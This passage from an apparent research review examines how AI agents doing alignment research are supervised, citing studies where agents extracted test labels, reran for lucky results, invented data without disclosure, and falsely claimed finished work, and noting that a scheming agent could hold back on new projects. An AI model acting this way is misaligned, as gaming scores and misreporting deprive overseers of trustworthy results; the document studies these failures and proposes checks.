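Nearly all of these cases involve a score, a checklist or a clear definition of a finished task. This may be because scores give agents a reason to cheat, or because they give people a way to catch cheating.

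There is good evidence that scoring encourages some kinds of cheating. An agent has no reason to rerun a model in the hope of a lucky result unless someone will keep the best one. Yang and colleagues included tasks designed to tempt agents into using test data improperly or reporting only favorable metrics, and in 42 runs no model did either. Anthropic's agents, which were trying to raise a score, extracted test labels in the April study and tried for lucky runs in both studies. The models and tasks differed, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it suggests that such behavior is more tempting when an agent is trying to raise a score.

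When Yang and colleagues removed the instructions that pushed agents to complete the task, the agents made up data just as often, but the rate at which they did it without disclosing it fell from 20.6% to 3.2%. A developer could apparently get much more honest reports by changing the instructions, but would still have to deal with agents that invent an input instead of stopping.

Agents also mislead people on tasks that aren't scored. *why do models task game* reports that the models that cheat most on long tasks also tend to be the ones that invent plausible answers to impossible questions, such as how to use a software tool that doesn't exist. The post treats this as weak evidence of a general tendency to make things up. If that is right, removing the score wouldn't stop models from misleading people.

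The tasks set by Lee and colleagues fall somewhere in between. About half were exploratory, with no single metric to improve, and the agents had to decide which experiment would answer the question. But the agents knew in advance what conditions the paper had to meet. In the shadow evaluation, which had no such score, Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking, though they defined it narrowly.

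The August monitor had a similar limit. Its categories included reading secret test data, tampering with the scoring program and forging results, along with a general category for any other way to raise the score without making the model safer. An agent that ignored an odd result or withheld a promising method wouldn't have fitted any of them. That was sensible for a study of reward hacking, but the 2.4% wouldn't include this kind of sabotage even if it had occurred.

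Even the counts of cheating on scored work are uncertain. UK AISI treats its figures for detected cheating as lower bounds because its monitor can miss cases. *Beyond fabrication* notes that nearly all the evidence about unreliable reports by research agents comes from expert review or a single AI judge. According to the paper, there is no known study that compares such verdicts, claim by claim, with labels from people who haven't seen the verdicts.

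Both explanations are therefore probably partly right. Scores encourage particular tricks, while false claims of finished work seem to have wider causes. The lack of reported misconduct in choosing questions and noticing anomalies is very weak evidence that it is rare, because hardly anyone has had a way to look for it.

Researchers could test the two explanations against each other by giving agents the same project with and without a score, planting a few odd transcripts in the data, and checking every run equally closely. Comparing how many planted transcripts the reports leave out would show whether a score makes agents less likely to mention them, but not whether an agent missed a transcript or chose not to mention it.

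## Keeping people in the missing stages, or supervising agents there

If reviewers can't find an agent's errors in some part of the research, one safeguard is to have people do that part. People could go on choosing the questions, following up odd results and deciding what the evidence shows, while agents write the code and run the experiments. Figures that OpenAI and Anthropic published in September 2026 suggest that both companies work roughly this way now.

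### Who directs the research today

OpenAI says in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it now has an automated research intern, which it defines as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. By mid-August, the research organization was running agents for the equivalent of 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. Before June, agents ran for less total time than people worked.

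OpenAI also sorted the agents' output by type of work, and high-level planning was a minimal share of it, even in August. This fits the claim that people set the direction, but the amount of text is a poor measure of influence. A plan for a month's work may fit on one page, while the code that carries it out runs to thousands of lines, so planning would be a small share of the output even if an agent chose every project.

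The company's success rates cover only tasks whose outcome it could determine, which probably excludes many fuzzy ones. Even so, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention.

Anthropic rates AI's role in its AI research and development on a scale from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the upper levels. At AL3, Claude does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, Claude completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises, which Anthropic describes as Claude "leads". An AL5 system would identify a problem, decide how to address it, and develop, test and deploy a solution. In August, 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development was at AL4, up from less than 1% in February. Over 90% was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

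Claude can "lead" a task that someone else chose. As Mint describes the scale, choosing the problem appears only at AL5, together with deployment. If agents began choosing problems while people still controlled deployment, the index might hardly change.

According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records and grouped them into 542 categories. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the level. The ratings could be too high or too low, which people could check by rating a sample of the same tasks.

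The index covers all of Anthropic's AI research, not just alignment. In one week in July, safety work took about 6% of the computing power for AI research and development, but about 12% of the AI-driven part. That would make safety computing about twice as likely to be AI-driven as research computing in general. Raj relays the company's caution in *AI is now building AI* that safety research can take a lot of time without much computing power, so these shares are a rough guide at best.

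Two months later, the outside group METR reported on Anthropic after spending 11 weeks examining its internal data and interviewing its staff. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that people remain in control and that much of the recent acceleration comes from using models as research assistants. It also saw "some signs that fully autonomous contributions will play a larger role soon". In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said METR had concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

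METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. But METR warns, according to Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, that this speedup may apply only to well-specified tasks that software or a language model can grade, and not to "messy" ones. The estimate may therefore have the same gap as the benchmarks. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), so outsiders can't check much of the estimate.

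The current arrangement may not last. Anthropic said in its stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI, which requires progress at twice the earlier pace. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) says she thinks Anthropic has already met it. She works at METR but had no part in the assessment and hasn't seen the redacted evidence. The threshold is about speed, so a company could meet it while people still choose every research question.

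### How a human choice becomes nominal

People can have the final say over which research gets done and still decide very little. Suppose a research lead has time to read 20 proposals a week. Agents write 400, a screening agent forwards the 20 it considers best, and the lead picks one. The screening agent has rejected 380 proposals, compared with the lead's 19. If it prefers safe extensions of earlier work to strange questions, the lead will never see a strange question, and the 20 proposals it forwards may still look good.

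The lead could check for this by reading a few randomly chosen rejected proposals. If 5% of the rejected proposals were better than the ones the agent forwarded, reading five a week for eight weeks would give an 87% chance of seeing at least one of them (1 − 0.95⁴⁰). The lead would still have to recognize it as better, which is hard because safety researchers agree so little about which proposals are good.

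Reading results takes time too. At OpenAI's ratio, a researcher who spent two hours a day checking agents' work would have about five minutes for each hour an agent ran. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review had already become the constraint at Anthropic by June.

Automated monitoring doesn't fill this gap. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, according to Mint. A monitoring system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reach a person. The system looks for dangerous behavior, so it isn't designed to catch an agent that spends a month on a pointless question.

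Africa wants to put people where their judgment matters most. He wants his team to concentrate on formalization and strategy and to build tools to handle implementation. He also thinks funders should stop paying people to implement experiments and instead back researchers with good taste, though he has low confidence in some of this advice. Choosing among 20 definitions drafted by an agent seems workable, since someone can read them in an afternoon, but it works less well if the right definition isn't among them.

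If people can't keep up even with this narrower job, developers will need ways of checking the choices that agents make.

### Writing up the method before the results

Chen and colleagues built one such check into their August study of ten alignment failures. Their agents produced far more methods than people could rerun, so each agent had to write a "mini-paper" before training a model. The mini-paper covered the motivation, at least five related works, the training objective, the data and the settings, but no results.

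A monitor running on Claude Opus 4.8 checked the code for forbidden shortcuts. Another monitor compared the code with the mini-paper and rejected the method if the two differed in any important way, or if the mini-paper omitted a detail needed to repeat the run. After approval, the mini-paper could not be changed, and the system posted it alongside the score. An agent that edited its code had to get approval again.

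This helps most with hypotheses and implementation. An agent can't invent a reason for its success after seeing the score, and people can find out what it tried without reading the code. The same approach might also have caught the launch script that left out four of Claude Fable 5's planned runs, because a monitor would have compared the script with the plan.

But an agent can describe a poor experiment accurately. If the plan lacks a control condition, the code will lack it too, and the monitor will find that they match. The mini-papers also don't seem to require a prediction, so they commit the agent to a method but not to what would count as failure. Adding predictions would help only partly. GPT-5.6 Sol preregistered its hypotheses in its shadow evaluation, but its experiments were still too small.

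A plan written in advance can't cover anomalies. The mini-papers come after someone has chosen the question, so they don't test that choice.

### Continuing a real project from its logs

An evaluator could test whether an agent would notice something odd by giving it a project in which people once noticed something odd. Bowkis and colleagues suggest giving an agent the code, meeting notes and working documents from a completed project and measuring how well it continues the work compared with people.

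For the emergent misalignment study, the evaluator might cut off the records just after the model rated its own alignment at 40 out of 100, with nothing in the files marking that number as important. The evaluator would then check whether the agent mentions the rating, and whether it stops investigating if it asks the model for a napalm recipe and the model refuses. Researchers who had never heard of the study would start from the same files, and the evaluator would compare their work with the agent's. Cutting off the records later, but before anyone had built the secure-code dataset, would test the agent's choice of controls.

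This check covers more stages than any other on the list. It could even cover the choice of question, if the project changed direction partway through. But the emergent misalignment study can't be used, because recent models' training data will include discussion of it. An evaluator needs well-documented projects that finished after the agent's training cutoff, and there may not be many.

Grading would also be difficult, since an agent that departs from what the team did may have had a better idea. The evaluator knows the outcome only for the anomalies the team pursued, so an agent that spotted something important the team overlooked might appear to have gone off topic. The records may also omit details that nobody thought worth writing down.

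Like any test of ability, this one wouldn't expose a scheming agent, which could do excellent work on an old project and hold back on a new one.

### Training on easier tasks

A developer could also try to improve agents' judgments by training them on a similar task that people can grade. In an example from Bowkis and colleagues, the real task is to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest. People can't reliably tell a good design from a bad one, but they can have an agent predict the results of existing honesty evaluations and check its answers. The developer would train the agent on these predictions and hope that it also gets better at design.

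This could work, because an agent that predicts well may have learned what leads models to lie, and that knowledge would help anyone designing a test. Training can improve prediction, as it did when GPT-4.1 learned to pick the better of two research ideas, but this isn't evidence that the model got better at coming up with ideas.

But the agent learns only how models behave in the evaluations it trains on. Suppose a model is honest whenever it recognizes a test. The agent could learn to predict the model's perfect scores, then design new tests that the model would also recognize. More training of the same kind wouldn't help, because all the agent's predictions would already be correct.

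Some people expect broad training on tasks with checkable answers to carry over to fuzzy tasks without special effort, and they can cite how well models already write. Bowkis and colleagues reply that people judge writing well, so models probably learned it from reliable feedback. That explanation wouldn't apply to tasks that people judge badly.

They suggest testing different kinds of training on older models. A developer would take a model whose training data ends early, train copies of it on different easy tasks, and see which copy does best on research problems that people have solved since. An earlier cutoff gives more solved problems to test on, but the model will be less like the ones developers want to use.

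In principle, this approach could work for any stage that has a gradable substitute. For anomalies, trainers could plant false results and reward agents for finding them, but the trainers would be planting only the kinds of error they had already thought of.

### Splitting a judgment into smaller ones

Scalable oversight methods help people supervise work they can't check directly. Many of them split a hard judgment into easier questions for people to answer, then combine the answers into a verdict on the whole. In debate, two agents argue for opposite answers and narrow their disagreement until it depends on a single step, which a person then judges.

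An invented case shows how debate might work on a choice of control condition. An agent has a training method meant to make a model less deceptive, and it plans to compare the trained model with the original. Its human supervisor wants to know whether this comparison would show that the method works.

1. One agent argues that it would, because the two models differ only in the training.
2. Its opponent objects that any extra training might make the model less deceptive, and asks for a control trained for just as long on ordinary conversations.
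3. The first agent cites an earlier study in which ordinary training had no effect.
4. The opponent points out that the study used a much larger model.
5. The person now has to decide only whether the earlier result is likely to apply to the smaller model.

If the person isn't sure, someone can run the control. Suppose the original model deceives in 40% of test conversations, the one trained on ordinary conversations in 30%, and the one trained with the new method in 15%. In the planned comparison, the method would have appeared to reduce deception by 25 percentage points, but 10 of those came from ordinary training.

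A frozen write-up would have let this mistake through. Debate caught it because one agent had a reason to look for what was missing. But if both debaters are copies of the same model, both may fail to think of the control. The new method may also have taught the model to recognize the test, in which case some of the remaining 15 points aren't a real improvement. The control with ordinary conversations can't rule that out.

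Controls are also a favorable case, because an experiment can often settle the argument. Bowkis and colleagues give the harder example of deciding how relevant an experiment on a model organism is to whether the next agent is scheming. Debate and similar methods assume that a person can answer the final question correctly, but experts may well disagree about this one. Splitting the problem up would still help if the smaller questions were easier, but it is unknown whether they usually are in alignment research.

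Combining the answers is difficult too. Debate suits a deductive argument, in which the conclusion follows if every step is true. The steps in a safety assessment have only some probability of being true, and those probabilities may be related. Suppose an assessment depends on four claims, and people correctly judge each to be 90% likely.

| How the four claims are related | Chance that all four are true |
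|---|---|
| They are true or false together | 90% |
| They are independent | 66% |
| At most one of them can be false | 60% |

The people in this example made no mistakes, but they can't say whether the risk is 10% or 40% without knowing how the claims are related. Engineers who write safety cases sometimes propose mapping these connections in a diagram called a Bayesian belief network. Bowkis and colleagues think this might help, though somebody has to know about a connection before they can draw it.

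Progress on debate has been slow. Africa says that even a very strong team at Google DeepMind ran into problems that were hard to foresee. One was that the juries were too correlated, so adding more of them presumably didn't help much.

### Condensing the research

Bowkis and colleagues propose "compactification" as an alternative to having an agent pick out the most important papers. An agent would periodically write a few new papers that capture what a large collection has shown. A separate agent would read only the new papers and try to predict the conclusions of the original ones. More accurate predictions would give a higher score, and developers could train agents to raise that score.

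If this worked, people could follow a research program by reading ten papers instead of a thousand. They could more easily judge the overall evidence and notice what nobody was studying. The papers an assessment relied on would also have fewer hidden connections between them.

However, the score measures how well the new papers convey the old conclusions, which may be wrong. If all thousand papers rest on the assumption that models can't recognize tests, a good condensation will repeat it. Condensing could at least make the assumption easier to spot, because someone reading ten papers is more likely to notice that they all rely on it than someone reading a thousand.

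Rare findings are more likely to be lost. Suppose 990 papers report no problem with a model and ten report a strange problem. A condensation that mentioned no problems would let the second agent predict 99% of the conclusions correctly. Developers could give more weight to unusual conclusions, but neither scheme would reward including an anomaly that no paper's conclusions mentioned, so people would still need to read some of the original transcripts.

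### Results that would change minds

The two sides could learn a lot from testing whether scores on graded alignment tasks predict experts' grades on open-ended alignment questions. Researchers would score a few dozen agents on problems like those in Anthropic's studies. They would then put the same agents through shadow evaluations on several unpublished alignment papers, with graders who didn't know which agent wrote which answer.

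Bowkis and colleagues would have less reason to think that graded tasks miss most of what matters if the agents with the best scores also got the best grades. If scores and grades were unrelated, Anthropic's successes on scored problems would be weak grounds for giving agents other kinds of research. The agents would need to be about the same age, because newer models tend to be better at everything, which alone would make scores and grades correlate.

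Disagreement among the experts limits how strong the correlation can be. If any two experts' grades correlate at r and the researchers average the grades of k experts, even a perfect measure of what the experts have in common would correlate with that average at only:

highest possible correlation = √(k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r))

If experts disagree as much as Falck and colleagues found (r = 0.30), the limit on the correlation is 0.55 for one expert and 0.90 for an average of ten. Researchers who use a single grader per paper could easily find a weak correlation and attribute it to the scored tasks when it came from disagreement among experts.

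Even a strong correlation wouldn't fully answer Bowkis and colleagues, because a score might also predict mistakes the experts share. They suggest another test that avoids this problem, in which one team has an agent hide errors in a collection of papers and a second team looks for them with the help of other agents.

If the second team found nearly all the errors, including missing controls and assumptions shared by many papers, that would be strong evidence against the claim that reviewers will miss what matters most. If it found only the coding mistakes, people who want to move quickly from scored problems to unscored ones should slow down.

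Africa might look for a tool that quickly turns a formal definition into predictions people can test. For instance, an agent might define deceptive alignment in a way that leads researchers to a failure they didn't know about, much as changing the questions did with GPT-4.1. If agents could do that repeatedly, he would have good reason to let them do more of the formalization.
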